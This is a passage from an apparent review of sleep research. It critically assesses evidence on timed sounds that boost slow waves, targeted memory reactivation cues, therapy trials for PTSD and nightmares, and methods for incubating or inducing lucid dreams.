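
### Shrinking effects, imperfect blinding and noisy tests

Later studies tended to find smaller effects. Harlow and colleagues' trend line falls from 0.99 in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021, and publication date accounted for 92% of the variation between studies that chance could not explain. They tested eight other explanations, including age, type of word pair and blinding, and none accounted for the decline. The negative figure for 2021 is weak evidence that the sounds harm memory, because it comes from a straight line fitted to only 14 results.

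Small samples can produce such a decline. In an experiment that tests 11 people twice, a gain is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.67 standard deviations of the individual gains. If the true gain were 0.2 standard deviations, such a study could reach significance only by overestimating it more than threefold. When journals prefer significant results, the first published effect is likely to be too large, and later results tend to be closer to the true value. Harlow and colleagues could not confirm that this had happened. The later studies were also small, with 11 to 24 people, and the trend remained when any single study was left out.

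Many participants also heard the sounds, and because the comparison night was silent, they could work out which night was which. In the five studies that reported this, 27 of 80 people (34%) had heard them, including eight of the 11 in the 2013 experiment. This may inflate the effect if people who expect the sounds to help try harder in the morning, or shrink it if people who think the noise spoiled their sleep do worse. The four results from double-blind studies averaged 0.03 and the other ten averaged 0.20, but both figures are too uncertain to show that blinding made the difference.

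Harlow and colleagues suggest playing sounds at random phases on the comparison night. This would hide the condition from the sleeper, but random sounds may themselves do harm. Roüast, Kumral and colleagues (2026), in *Random auditory stimulation during sleep disturbs traveling slow waves and declarative memory*, played a sound every 9.5 seconds during an afternoon nap, regardless of the sleeper's brain activity. The 20 participants had about half as many slow waves per minute as during a silent nap, and less slow-wave sleep. Their score for remembering visual and spatial material fell from 53.4 to 47.3, while verbal memory did not change. If random sounds impair memory, timed sounds could beat them without being any better than silence, so a convincing trial would need to compare timed sounds with both random sounds and silence.

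The memory test is the other weak point. The usual score is the number of words recalled in the morning minus the number recalled the evening before. These two numbers are closely correlated (0.95), so the subtraction removes most of the lasting differences between people and leaves a lot of chance variation. Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a test ranks the same people on different occasions, from 0 (pure noise) to 1. Harlow and colleagues estimated this score's reliability at 0.01 from seven data sets with 110 people.

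Noise makes a real effect look smaller:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.01, a true effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.05. But the estimate of 0.01 is hard to take literally, because it would mean that the effect of about 1 in the 2013 experiment was either a fluke or the result of a true effect of 10 standard deviations, which is absurd. In the same data, people's scores on the two nights had a correlation of 0.46. Harlow and colleagues call this surprising, because scores that were pure noise would not correlate like that. If 0.46 is the better estimate of reliability, a true effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.34. The test is poor either way, and a study of 19 people that finds no effect, like the one in New York, cannot rule out a modest benefit.

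Selective publication inflates the average effect, unreliable tests shrink it, and poor blinding could do either. The evidence is consistent with either a small improvement in young adults' memory for word pairs or no improvement.

### Older adults, children and patients

Older people might have the most to gain because their slow waves are smaller. The phase-locked loop study described earlier found better recall with sounds in 13 people aged 60 to 84. *Sleep-Based Interventions in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the sounds increased slow-wave activity only during the blocks when they were playing, not over the whole night.

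Later results were less encouraging. In a direct comparison described by Harrington and Cairney, people aged 49 to 63 showed a much weaker brain response than young adults and no gain in memory. In men aged 35 to 48, and in people aged 62 to 86 with mild cognitive impairment, the sounds strengthened slow waves but did not improve memory. Ageing may damage other parts of the memory system, so that larger slow waves are no longer enough.

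In one study of children aged 8 to 12, with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the sounds improved memory for word pairs that earned a cash reward but not for other pairs. The children with ADHD also became faster at a working-memory task. In a study of adults with major depression, which did not test memory, the sounds increased slow waves but also fast beta waves, which can be a sign of arousal. Work on insomnia is also at an early stage. *Closed‐loop auditory stimulation of slow‐wave sleep in chronic insomnia* (Dudysová, Janků and colleagues, 2024) is a pilot study.

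Researchers have also used tones during sleep to reduce abnormal EEG spikes in children with a mild form of epilepsy. *Auditory stimulation during sleep suppresses spike activity in benign epilepsy* reports the strongest reduction when the tone came after a random delay of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, so the treatment did not depend on precise timing.

### A consumer headband tested at home

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories. In *The Effect of Closed‐Loop Auditory Stimulation on Memory Consolidation and Sleep Physiology*, Baldassarri, Bergamo and colleagues (2025) tested the Dreem 2, a consumer headband, in people's homes. They declare no conflicts of interest. The 34 participants, aged 18 to 35, learned Italian "translations" of 40 invented words. Half the participants then slept for one night with the headband's sounds on, and the other half wore it with the sounds off.

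The sounds produced extra slow oscillations on average, but only 11 of the 17 people who heard them had a larger response than after silent triggers. Memory did not improve the next morning or two days later, and neither did reaction times. People whose brains responded more strongly to the sounds did worse on the memory test, although this link comes from only 17 people. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger wave means success. Baldassarri and colleagues suggest that a strong response may partly reflect arousal.

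The trial had several weaknesses. Participants turned on the sounds themselves in an app, so they knew which group they were in, and the researchers assigned the groups by order of recruitment instead of at random. People forgot very little over the two days, so the test left little room for improvement. The headband plays sound through the bone of the forehead and can lose contact when the sleeper moves. NextSense's Smartbuds and the Muse headband use different hardware, so this trial does not show whether they work.

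Baldassarri and colleagues know of only one earlier home study that tested the effect on memory, and it also found no benefit. Other home studies mostly measured slow waves. One found faster reactions, but in people short of sleep.

Combining sound with electric current has not produced better results so far. Hausdorf and colleagues added a weak direct current to the sounds and found no improvement in memory (discussed in Sheybani, 2026, *Combining Stimulation Protocols to Probe Memory Consolidation*).

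### Whether people sleep better

The experiments give little sign that the sounds help people sleep better, a benefit that could make a device worth buying even if it did not improve memory. In the 2013 study, slow-wave sleep took up 29.1% of the stimulation period with sounds and 28.7% without, and people rated their sleep quality and how rested they felt about the same after both nights. The older adults whose memory improved did not report better sleep. Stanyer and colleagues found no significant change in the stages or amount of sleep in young or older adults. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* concludes that the extra slow waves add at best a marginal amount of slow-wave sleep.

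Well-timed sounds do not appear to disturb sleep much in a single night. *Changes in cross-frequency coupling following closed-loop auditory stimulation* reports an average of nine arousals with sounds and 11 without, in nine people. In the 2013 experiment, the rate of movement arousals was the same with and without sounds. But a modest increase could easily go undetected in such small groups, and in both the 2013 and 2019 experiments the system stopped playing sounds when the sleeper woke or had an arousal. Most of the volunteers in 2013 still noticed the clicks, and Ngo and colleagues mention rare cases in which a brief arousal occurred before the sounds stopped.

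At home, both groups in Baldassarri and colleagues' trial slept for about seven hours, including about 94 minutes of deep sleep. The group that heard sounds spent 23 minutes awake after first falling asleep, compared with 15 minutes in the silent group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no more brief arousals than on the night before. But that was the participants' first night with the headband, and people often sleep badly with unfamiliar equipment, so the comparison could have missed a small disturbance.

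## Replaying learned cues to change memories

Targeted memory reactivation (TMR) uses cues from something the sleeper learned while awake, unlike the clicks described so far, which mean nothing to the sleeper. An experimenter can therefore choose which memory to act on. In theory, the cue prompts the brain to replay that memory once more. More experiments support a memory benefit from TMR than from timed clicks, but the average benefit is small. There is also evidence that if a cue disturbs sleep, it can weaken the memory it was meant to strengthen.

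### How an experiment works

In 2007, Rasch and colleagues had people learn the locations of objects while smelling roses. *Improving Human Memory by Manipulating Consolidation During Sleep* (Whitmore, 2022) reports that people who smelled roses again during slow-wave sleep remembered the locations better than people who did not. The smell had no effect on people who had smelled it only while asleep. In 2009, Rudoy and colleagues gave each object its own sound, which let them target individual memories.

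1. People learn, for example, where several dozen pictures belong on a screen. Each picture comes with a matching sound, such as a meow for a cat.
2. They take a memory test. The researchers then divide the pictures into two sets that the person remembers about equally well.
3. The person sleeps. When the EEG shows stable non-REM sleep, the researchers quietly play the sounds for one set, and they pause if the sleeper shows signs of waking.
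4. After waking, the person takes the same test again.

The effect of the cues is the change for cued items minus the change for uncued items:

effect = (after − before, cued) − (after − before, uncued).

Suppose someone places 30 of 40 pictures correctly in each set before sleep, then 29 of the cued set and 26 of the uncued set afterwards. The effect of cueing is (29 − 30) − (26 − 30) = 3 pictures. The person remembered no more than before, but forgot fewer of the cued pictures. A bad night or a tired morning affects both sets, so the subtraction largely removes its influence.

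TMR depends on what a person learned beforehand, so it does not teach a sleeper anything new. The same cues seem to help memory little when people are awake. Hoffman, Foley and Tanrıverdi (2025), in *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn’t work*, played cues for Japanese words while people played the video game Tetris. The cues impaired memory in one experiment and had no effect in two others.

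### The average effect

*Promoting memory consolidation during sleep* (Hu et al., 2020) pooled 91 experiments with 2,004 people. The effect size was 0.29, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical cued score would be higher than about 61% of uncued scores, compared with 50% if the cues did nothing.

The table gives the results by sleep stage and, for cues in non-REM sleep only, by type of memory. Hu and colleagues removed a few extreme results before calculating these figures.

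| | Results pooled | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage in which people heard or smelled the cues** | | | |
| N2 | 13 | 0.32 | 0.04 to 0.60 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 174 | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| REM sleep | 15 | −0.06 | −0.31 to 0.18 |
| Awake | 30 | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.23 |
| **Type of memory (non-REM cues)** | | | |
| Movement skills | 23 | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| Language learning | 13 | 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
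| Locations | 43 | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| Paired items | 30 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Emotional memories | 12 | 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.33 |
| Fear memories | 4 | 0.02 | −0.68 to 0.72 |

Smells, spoken words and other sounds worked about equally well, and a short nap was as good as a full night. The REM figure comes from only seven experiments and is too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit. It excludes two experiments from around 1990, with ten people each, that reported implausibly large effect sizes above 3.

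The overall figure of 0.29 is probably too high, because the results showed the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Most of the corrections Hu and colleagues tried reduced the effect to between 0.13 and 0.21, but one, which assumed that journals strongly favour positive results, reduced it to −0.05. Unpublished results averaged 0.18, which was not clearly above zero. Only 72 of the 212 results were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with an average of 22 people per experiment.

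Later results are mixed. Wick and Rasch found no overall benefit in a vocabulary task that had shown one before, and *No Evidence for a Targeted Memory Reactivation Effect on Word-Meaning Priming* reports another null result. Rakowska and colleagues found that cues improved a finger-tapping skill after ten days but not after one day, and that the benefit was gone six to eight weeks later.

ManyBeds, a larger replication of Rudoy's 2009 experiment, is under way. Beitner and Feld (2026) describe the project in *Reactivating memory, replicating science* and say the size and robustness of the effect remain uncertain. The original experiment had 12 participants, and Hu and colleagues calculated its effect size as 0.48, with an interval from −0.08 to 1.04.

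### Timing cues to slow oscillations

Most of these experiments played cues without regard to the phase of the slow oscillation. If replay works best in the up-state, a closed-loop system that times the cues to it should improve the results.

Ngo and Staresina (2022), in *Shaping overnight consolidation via slow-oscillation closed-loop targeted memory reactivation*, tested this in 24 people. In the evening, participants studied 120 verbs, 20 with each of six pairs of a picture and a matching sound, such as a car and a starting engine. During the first half of the night, the system played one of these sounds only in up-states and another only in down-states. It detected an up-state when the EEG peaked above 35 µV and a down-state when it dipped below −75 µV, and it waited eight seconds after each sound.

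By morning, people had forgotten 5% of the verbs linked to the up-state sound and 15% of those linked to the down-state sound. They had forgotten 12% of the verbs that received no cue, which did not differ significantly from either rate. The experiment suggests that timing matters, but it can't show whether up-state cues help, down-state cues harm, or both.

The EEG recordings give some support to the idea that up-state cues trigger replay. Ngo and Staresina had also recorded each person's brain activity while they were awake and looking at pictures. After an up-state cue during sleep, activity resembling the response to the right category of picture reappeared, mainly in the second slow wave after the sound. They found no such pattern after down-state cues. Up-state cues also produced stronger spindle activity.

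Other experiments give weaker support. Göldi and colleagues (2019), in *Increased neuronal signatures of targeted memory reactivation during slow-wave up states*, found that foreign words cued in up-states were remembered better than uncued words, but not significantly better than words cued in down-states. The gain was about 10%, no more than in earlier studies that didn't time the cues, although those studies repeated each cue about twice as often. Another experiment, with word pairs, found no difference between the phases.

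Spindles may also limit when cues work. After one spindle, the brain rarely produces another for three to six seconds. Antony and colleagues tracked spindles live and found that cues improved memory more when played just after this gap than during it. In two other studies, a second sound soon after the cue cancelled the benefit. A device that plays learned cues and also boosts slow waves with clicks might therefore lose some of the cues' benefit, though this is a prediction.

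### Cues that disturb sleep

Göldi and Rasch (2019), in *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home*, gave 66 people an MP3 player that repeated newly learned foreign words over three nights, with nobody there to stop the words if the sleeper stirred. The 15 people who slept undisturbed on the first night remembered cued words about 12 percentage points better than uncued ones. The 32 who slept badly for other reasons, such as uncomfortable headphones, showed no benefit from the cues. The remaining 19, who said the words had woken them, remembered cued words less well than uncued ones.

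These were people's own reports, without any EEG. A laboratory experiment then found a similar pattern. In *Targeted memory reactivation of face-name learning* (Whitmore, Bassard and Paller, 2022), 24 people learned the names and faces of 80 imaginary pupils in two classes, then heard some of the names from one class during a nap. Average recall rose from 36.96 to 37.71 names in the cued class and from 37.08 to 37.29 in the other. The difference between these gains, 0.54 of a name, is indistinguishable from zero. But people with more slow-wave sleep benefited more, as did those whose sleep the sounds disturbed less. These tended to be the same people, so the study could not separate the two factors.

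Whitmore and Paller (2023), in *Sleep disruption by memory cues selectively weakens reactivated memories*, therefore disturbed sleep on purpose. Their 24 participants, aged 18 to 30, learned the locations of 75 objects, each with its own sound, until they had placed every object within 3 centimetres of the right spot. The researchers divided the objects into three sets of 25 that participants remembered equally well. During an afternoon nap, they played the sounds for one set loudly, played those for another softly, and played none for the third.

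The researchers first used a bicycle bell to find the volume that just roused each sleeper. The loud sounds, at about 43 decibels, were meant to cause brief arousals without waking people for long, while the soft ones, at about 28 decibels, were meant to cause no arousals. Each sound played once, at least ten seconds after the previous one.

On average, people placed objects 6.8 centimetres from the right spot before the nap and 7.5 centimetres from it afterwards. Their accuracy fell more for cued objects than for uncued ones. Volume made no significant difference, but the soft sounds had not worked as intended, because an arousal followed 43% of them, compared with 58% of the loud ones. When Whitmore and Paller sorted the cued objects by whether an arousal occurred in the ten seconds after the sound, they found more forgetting for objects cued with an arousal than for uncued objects. Objects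 cued without an arousal fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

Whitmore and Paller propose that replay puts a memory into a state in which it can change, and that undisturbed sleep then stabilises it. If an arousal interrupts this process, errors can enter the memory. The idea fits older findings in rats, which forgot what they had learned when an electroconvulsive shock followed a reminder. It also fits results from people with epilepsy, whose cued memories weakened when abnormal discharges occurred in the hippocampus during sleep. To explain the forgetting that occurred without a visible arousal, Whitmore and Paller suggest that the EEG may miss very small arousals, or that an arousal may also damage related memories that the brain has recently replayed.

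The experiment gives fairly good evidence that cueing during a badly disturbed nap can weaken memories, because the researchers chose which objects to cue. It is less clear that the arousals caused this. The researchers controlled only the volume, which had no significant effect, and arousals may have been more common when sleep was already too light for replay to work. The study also had no group that napped with only soft sounds. People took the second test minutes after waking, and a full night's sleep might have restored the memories.

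This matters most at home, where wearable devices often miss arousals. Whitmore's dissertation also describes a system in which a smartwatch estimates when the wearer is in deep sleep and a phone plays the cues. In the first experiment, the cues did not improve memory overall. People benefited more when more of their cues played during deep sleep and when the sounds were quieter. Whitmore changed the settings accordingly, and the cues helped in the second experiment.

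Some home studies report much larger effects with smells, which are less likely to wake people. Neumann and colleagues asked 11-year-olds to study English vocabulary beside an incense stick and then keep one by the bed, and found effect sizes of 0.6 to 1.2. But the children knew whether they had the incense, and nobody recorded their sleep.

### Effects on other memories

The usual experiment can hide harm to uncued memories. If cueing one set of pictures made people forget the other, the difference between the sets would look like a benefit of cueing. Hu and colleagues' results give one reason to doubt that this explains the average effect. They found almost the same effect when studies compared separate groups of people (0.28) as when they compared items within the same person (0.25). If the cues worked mainly by damaging memory for uncued items, the within-person effect should be clearly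 larger.

Related memories are more vulnerable. Joensen and colleagues (2022) taught people word pairs that shared a word, such as "hammer – office" and "hammer – Cardi B" (example from Neuroscience News, *Sound Cues During Sleep Could Help People to Forget Specific Memories*). After hearing "hammer" while asleep, people remembered the first pair better and the second worse. This happened only with pairs they had not practised recalling before sleep, which suggests even a short test can protect a memory.

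The timing of the lessons may also matter. When people in an experiment by Oyarzún and colleagues learned overlapping locations in quick succession, cues had a small positive effect that could be due to chance. When the lessons were separated by a delay, the cues impaired memory, with an effect size of −0.44 in 28 people. However, Schechtman and colleagues found that a sound linked to six pictures helped memory as much as a sound linked to one, so replaying several memories together doesn't necessarily weaken them.

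Cues can also change which kinds of detail people remember. Siefert and colleagues taught people about families of invented satellites, then played some of the satellites' names during a nap. The cues improved memory for the features unique to each satellite but impaired memory for the features shared by its family. This could do more harm than good for a student who needs to understand a general category.

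There is little evidence so far that cues create false memories. Hu and colleagues found four experiments, with 66 people in total, that tested this. Several used lists of related words, which often lead people to "remember" a word that was never on the list. The cues did not increase false memories (effect size −0.01, interval −0.20 to 0.18), though a small effect is still possible. The experiments cued people only in non-REM sleep. They also tested ordinary errors about word lists and images, so they are weak evidence on whether someone could deliberately plant a false memory of a personal event.

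There is more evidence for using learned cues to induce forgetting. Simon and colleagues taught 18 people to associate a tone with forgetting, then played it during slow-wave sleep together with the sounds of certain objects. A week later, people recalled fewer of those objects. In a later experiment, another group taught people to treat a sound as an instruction to suppress a memory, but playing it during sleep did not increase forgetting.

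### Painful memories and clinical trials

Clinicians would like to use TMR to strengthen what patients learn in therapy, but laboratory results for emotional memories are inconsistent. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep*, Denis and Payne (2024) tested 31 people and found that cues improved memory for neutral objects but not negative ones. Hutchison and colleagues found that cues during REM sleep made negative pictures less upsetting, while cues during slow-wave sleep did not. Preliminary findings in *Targeted memory reactivation during REM sleep* suggest that REM cues may instead increase the brain's response to negative pictures. The editorial *How does sleep help regulate negative emotion?* describes a study of embarrassment that found no effect in either stage.

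In Hu and colleagues' analysis, the average effect on fear memories, 0.02, combines a reduction in fear in one experiment with 15 people (0.51), a result in the opposite direction in another with 46 (−0.71), and no clear effect in a third. Hu and colleagues also report a significant effect of 0.44 when they ignore the direction of each result. But ignoring the minus signs makes an average positive even if the results are only noise, so this figure is weak evidence that the cues do anything. If the cues do have an effect, some may strengthen the fear that therapy is meant to reduce.

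In the third experiment, a clinical one, Rihm and colleagues released a smell while 36 people had exposure therapy for spider phobia, then released it again during a nap. The smell increased sleep spindles but did not improve the result of the therapy. In a trial with schizophrenia patients, cues strengthened the link between slow oscillations and spindles without improving memory. With timed clicks, too, a stronger brain response did not mean a better outcome.

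Hein van Marle's group in the Netherlands tested TMR in 33 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Each had one session of eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which patients recalled a traumatic memory while attending to distracting clicks. That night, 17 patients heard the clicks again, timed to their slow oscillations, and 16 had a sham night. The clicks strengthened slow oscillations and spindles. Patients who heard them also avoided less than the sham group, relative to before, when they later listened to an account of the traumatic event. Those with stronger brain responses improved more in their overall PTSD symptoms, but this is only a correlation within a group of 17. The trial mainly suggests that the method is feasible, because it covered a single night and found a clinical advantage in one of several measures.

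The nightmare results are stronger. In imagery rehearsal therapy, patients invent a better ending for a recurring nightmare and practise imagining it. Schwartz and colleagues gave this therapy to 36 patients, half of whom practised while a piano chord played. All the patients then wore a headband at home for two weeks that played the chord during REM sleep. Weekly nightmares fell from 2.94 to 0.19 among those who had linked the chord to the new ending, and from 2.58 to 1.02 among those who had not. The difference was still present three months later. Because both groups heard the same sound at night, the sound alone can't explain the result. It is a real improvement in a symptom, though it comes from 18 people per group and from patients' own dream diaries. (Cues can also alter dreams in people without nightmares, as the next section describes.)

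The headband trial mentioned earlier tested a similar design in 48 patients with social anxiety. All of them practised public speaking in virtual reality, and half heard a sound while they received positive feedback. After a week of hearing the sound in REM sleep, this group reported no less anxiety than the other. Patients who received more cues had calmer heart rhythms under stress, but the researchers did not control the number of cues, so better sleep could explain both the extra cues and the calmer rhythms.

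*Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting* reports a larger home study, with 80 healthy people. Participants first used imagery rescripting, in which a person imagines a bad memory taking a better course. For two to five nights, a wearable EEG device then played words from the revised version to some participants, while others heard neutral words or none. Hearing words from the revised version made the memories less vivid, distressing and arousing than rescripting alone did. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they have not yet repeated the study in patients.

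Researchers know little about whether cueing painful memories causes distress. Van Marle's group found that the clicks neither disturbed sleep nor triggered nightmares. This is reassuring, but the study covered only 17 people on one night. In another study, healthy volunteers watched a distressing film while exposed to a smell. Releasing the smell again during deep sleep did not reduce their intrusive memories of the film.

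In the treatment trials, patients heard cues linked to a therapy session or its positive outcome. A cue linked to an untreated trauma, or to a session that went badly, could have a different effect. Whitmore and Paller suggest that cues which disturb sleep might one day help to weaken traumatic memories. Their proposal would mean deliberately interrupting the sleep of people who often sleep badly already.

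## Inducing and steering dreams

The piano chord in the nightmare trial worked because patients had rehearsed a new ending to their dream while awake. Other techniques aim to bring a chosen theme into any dream, or to make the sleeper lucid, meaning aware that they are dreaming. A theme is fairly easy to introduce in the first minutes of sleep, but lucid dreams are much harder to produce on demand. There is also less evidence that lucid dreams relieve distressing dreams than that learned cues do.

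### How the Dormio device works

Ancient Greeks slept in the temples of Asclepius, the god of healing, hoping he would visit them in a dream. Modern attempts to choose a dream by thinking about it beforehand have had mixed results (Haar Horowitz, Konkoly and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*). In two studies, people silently repeated a question such as "Will I succeed on my exams?" as they fell asleep. They dreamt about its subject, but no more often than about other worries or than on other nights.

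Targeted dream incubation (TDI) repeats a reminder many times and collects each dream within minutes. Thomas Edison and Salvador Dalí are said to have done something similar by dozing while holding a heavy object. When their muscles relaxed, the object fell and woke them, and they noted what they had just dreamt. Dormio, a hand-worn device from the MIT Media Lab, automates this. *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance* (Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) describes how the device works.

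1. The person lies down, and a recorded voice asks them to think of a theme, such as a tree.
2. Sensors track heart rate, skin conductance and the muscles that close the hand. A change of more than five heartbeats a minute, or a large enough change in either of the other signals, counts as sleep onset.
3. A timer lets the person sleep for another one to five minutes.
4. The voice wakes them and asks what is going through their mind, and a laptop or phone records the answer.
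5. The voice repeats the theme, and the person goes back to sleep.

The device doesn't need EEG or precise timing, because the prompt only has to come within a few minutes of sleep onset. *Targeted dream incubation at a distance* presents a version that people can use remotely without sensors.

### Dreaming of trees

The main controlled test involved 49 people, mostly from MIT, who came to the laboratory in the afternoon for 45 minutes of rest. Haar Horowitz and colleagues randomly assigned them to nap or stay awake, and to hear a reminder either to think of a tree or to observe their thoughts. Afterwards, everyone wrote a story that included the word "tree", listed unusual uses for a tree, and named a verb for each of 31 nouns, many of them related to trees. Raters who did not know which group each participant was in scored the stories and lists, and online workers scored the verbs. The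 creativity score in the table averages the three tasks and is measured in standard deviations from the average for all participants.

| Group | People | Reports that mentioned a tree | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep, "think of a tree" | 13 | 70.3% | 0.79 |
| Asleep, "observe your thoughts" | 12 | 1.4% | −0.07 |
| Awake, "think of a tree" | 12 | 52.4% | −0.32 |
| Awake, "observe your thoughts" | 12 | 0% | −0.47 |

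The prompt clearly changed what sleepers reported. Discover gives a figure of 67% from a 2020 paper, but that paper appears to describe the same volunteers, so it is not a second confirmation. It is less clear how many of these reports were dreams. People who stayed awake also mentioned trees 52% of the time, and with groups this small, the gap between that and the sleepers' 70% could be due to chance. Some sleepers may have just remembered the instruction. In the 2026 study, one report that counted as a success was about a teapot, and the person said the tree came to mind because they had remembered the instruction. Another participant reported becoming a fly, nearly getting squashed in a living room and escaping to a tree in the backyard, which is much more like a dream.

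Prompted sleepers scored 0.86 higher on creativity than unprompted sleepers, an effect size of about 1.4. Thinking about trees while awake did not produce a similar score, so having the theme in mind for 45 minutes can't fully explain the difference. People who mentioned trees more often also scored higher, and eight of the 13 prompted sleepers reused material from their reports in their stories. One who had dreamt of lumberjacks later listed "source of income for lumberjacks" as a use for a tree.

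But the experiment was small, and the finding that sleep and the prompt did more together than their separate effects would predict was only just significant (p = 0.049). None of the three tasks showed it on its own. No group was given a different theme, such as a fork, so any prompt that made people attend to their dreams might have worked as well. People did the tasks straight after the nap, and nearly all concerned trees, so the experiment can't show that TDI makes people more creative in general or that the effect lasts beyond the afternoon.

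Themes can also carry over into REM sleep. In the 2026 pilot study, Haar Horowitz and colleagues prompted 11 people at sleep onset, then let them sleep on. Eight reached REM sleep, and four of these mentioned a tree in their first REM report, an average of 24 minutes after their last report from sleep onset. With further reminders, seven of the eight mentioned a tree at least once. Unprompted sleepers in the earlier experiment rarely mentioned trees, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the pilot did not include an unprompted group, and by then the participants knew which dreams the researchers hoped for.

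A strong experience before sleep can have a similar effect without any prompts. Discover magazine describes a Montreal experiment in which people flew through a virtual landscape for 15 minutes. Flying dreams became about five times as common in laboratory naps and eight times as common that night at home. Jennifer Windt, a philosopher who studies dreaming, told the magazine that researchers can nudge dreams in a direction but probably can't "strictly script them".

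### Unsolved puzzles in REM sleep

The common stories of discoveries made in dreams don't show that the dreams produced the ideas. *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Morris and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to control which problems people dreamt about. The researchers recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom had lucid dreams at least once a month, and analysed 35 nights in the laboratory.

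Each evening, participants tried to solve puzzles that required a new approach more than step-by-step reasoning. Each puzzle had its own 15-second soundtrack, and the session continued until participants had failed to solve four. The researchers asked them to work on a puzzle if they heard its soundtrack in a dream, for instance by asking a dream character for help. During REM sleep after 4 am, the researchers quietly played the soundtracks of two of the four unsolved puzzles, chosen at random, and lowered or paused the sound at any sign of arousal.

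Playing a puzzle's soundtrack made the odds that the puzzle would turn up in a dream about six times as high, as judged by raters who didn't know which soundtracks had been played. In *Investigating dreams by strategically presenting sounds during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Morris and colleagues had already used sounds to bring waking experiences into dreams.

It is doubtful that the cues helped people solve the puzzles. In the morning, people solved 30% of the cued puzzles and 22% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamt about and 17% of the rest, but someone who is absorbed in a puzzle, or already close to the answer, might be more likely both to dream about it and to solve it.

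Konkoly and colleagues then separately analysed the 12 people who had dreamt more about cued puzzles than uncued ones. This group solved 40% of the cued puzzles and 20% of the others (p = 0.046). In the remaining eight people, the difference tended in the opposite direction. The researchers divided people by how they had responded to the sounds, and did so after finding no overall effect, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their conclusion that REM dreams can contribute to problem-solving is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

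Deliberately working on a puzzle in a dream did not obviously help people solve it. They solved one of the nine puzzles they had worked on in lucid dreams, compared with six of the 13 that came up in ordinary dreams. One lucid dreamer turned a friend into the experimenter and asked her for the answer, but the friend didn't give it.

In an earlier study, Sanders and colleagues played sounds linked to puzzles during slow-wave sleep instead and found a clearer benefit. Participants solved 32% of the cued puzzles and 21% of the others. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026) offers a possible reason for the weaker result in REM sleep. People who had REM sleep between two attempts at a riddle loosened some strong but unhelpful associations, but REM sleep alone did not make them more likely to solve it.

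### Signals from a lucid dream

Most muscles go slack in REM sleep, but the eyes still move. A lucid dreamer can therefore signal to the laboratory by looking far left, far right, far left and far right again, a pattern agreed on before sleep. Electrodes near the eyes record it as large, even swings, distinct from ordinary rapid eye movements. Some laboratories also have dreamers signal by sniffing. Sniffs show up in a recording of nasal airflow and distract the dreamer less. In *Lucid dreaming of a prior virtual-reality experience with ego-transcendent qualities* (2025), a second rater checked the possible signals independently.

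The signals allow communication in both directions. Experimenters play a sound or ask a question, and the dreamer replies with the eyes or, according to Scientific American's *The New Science of Controlling Lucid Dreams*, by frowning or clenching a hand. In the puzzle experiment, one woman signalled with her eyes that she was lucid, heard the title of a puzzle and sniffed to show that she was working on it. She later described asking a friend's family for help and watching the daughter get on a seesaw, which made her notice that the scales in the puzzle weren't level. She never solved it. (Whether a dreamer could give or withdraw permission in this way is a question for the section on consent.)

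Researchers disagree about whether people who signal are fully asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* argues that signalling almost always comes with an arousal, in which the dreamer regains some of the control over movement that people have when awake. On this view, a signalled lucid dream is a conscious form of waking up. Konkoly and colleagues themselves excluded one night because they had played puzzle sounds during a hybrid state. The signal still shows that a person was aware and able to follow instructions at a known moment, which a report given hours later cannot show.

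### How often cues produce lucid dreams

To induce lucid dreams, researchers usually combine training before sleep with cues during REM sleep. In targeted lucidity reactivation, people spend about 20 minutes learning to associate a cue, such as three rising beeps, with a state of mind in which they notice whether they are dreaming. A device then repeats the cue during REM sleep. Researchers hope the cue will enter the dream and bring back that state of mind. Flashing lights and vibrations can also serve as cues.

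Success rates vary widely. Researchers in the Netherlands and Italy gave 40 people this kind of training with lights, sounds and touch before each of two morning naps, then repeated the cues during REM sleep in one of the naps. Eye signals confirmed lucid dreams in 65% of participants in the Dutch laboratory and 45% in the Italian one. These totals don't show how much the cues added, because everyone had the training before both naps. In the puzzle experiment, only six of the 20 participants signalled from a lucid dream, although most of the group were experienced lucid dreamers. In *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion* (2026), researchers played cues in every REM period after 4 am, and the only participant who became lucid already had frequent lucid dreams.

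People can now use the method at home with a phone app. PsyPost describes a first experiment in which people did the training each night and the app replayed the sounds six hours later, starting quietly. They reported an average of 0.74 lucid dreams per week before the study and 2.11 in the week with the app. This comparison probably overstates the app's effect. People remember more dreams, including lucid ones, when they start paying attention to them, so the number would rise even if the sounds did nothing. In *Virtual reality as a metacognitive training tool for lucid dreaming* (2026), all three groups reported far more dreams at the start of the study than they had estimated beforehand, and the number then declined.

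Home studies like these rely on what people report in the morning, with no signal to check it against. People may also forget dreams they had. For six puzzles in the puzzle experiment, people answered the puzzle's sound with sniffs during the night but did not remember dreaming about the puzzle when they woke.

### Electric current and ultrasound

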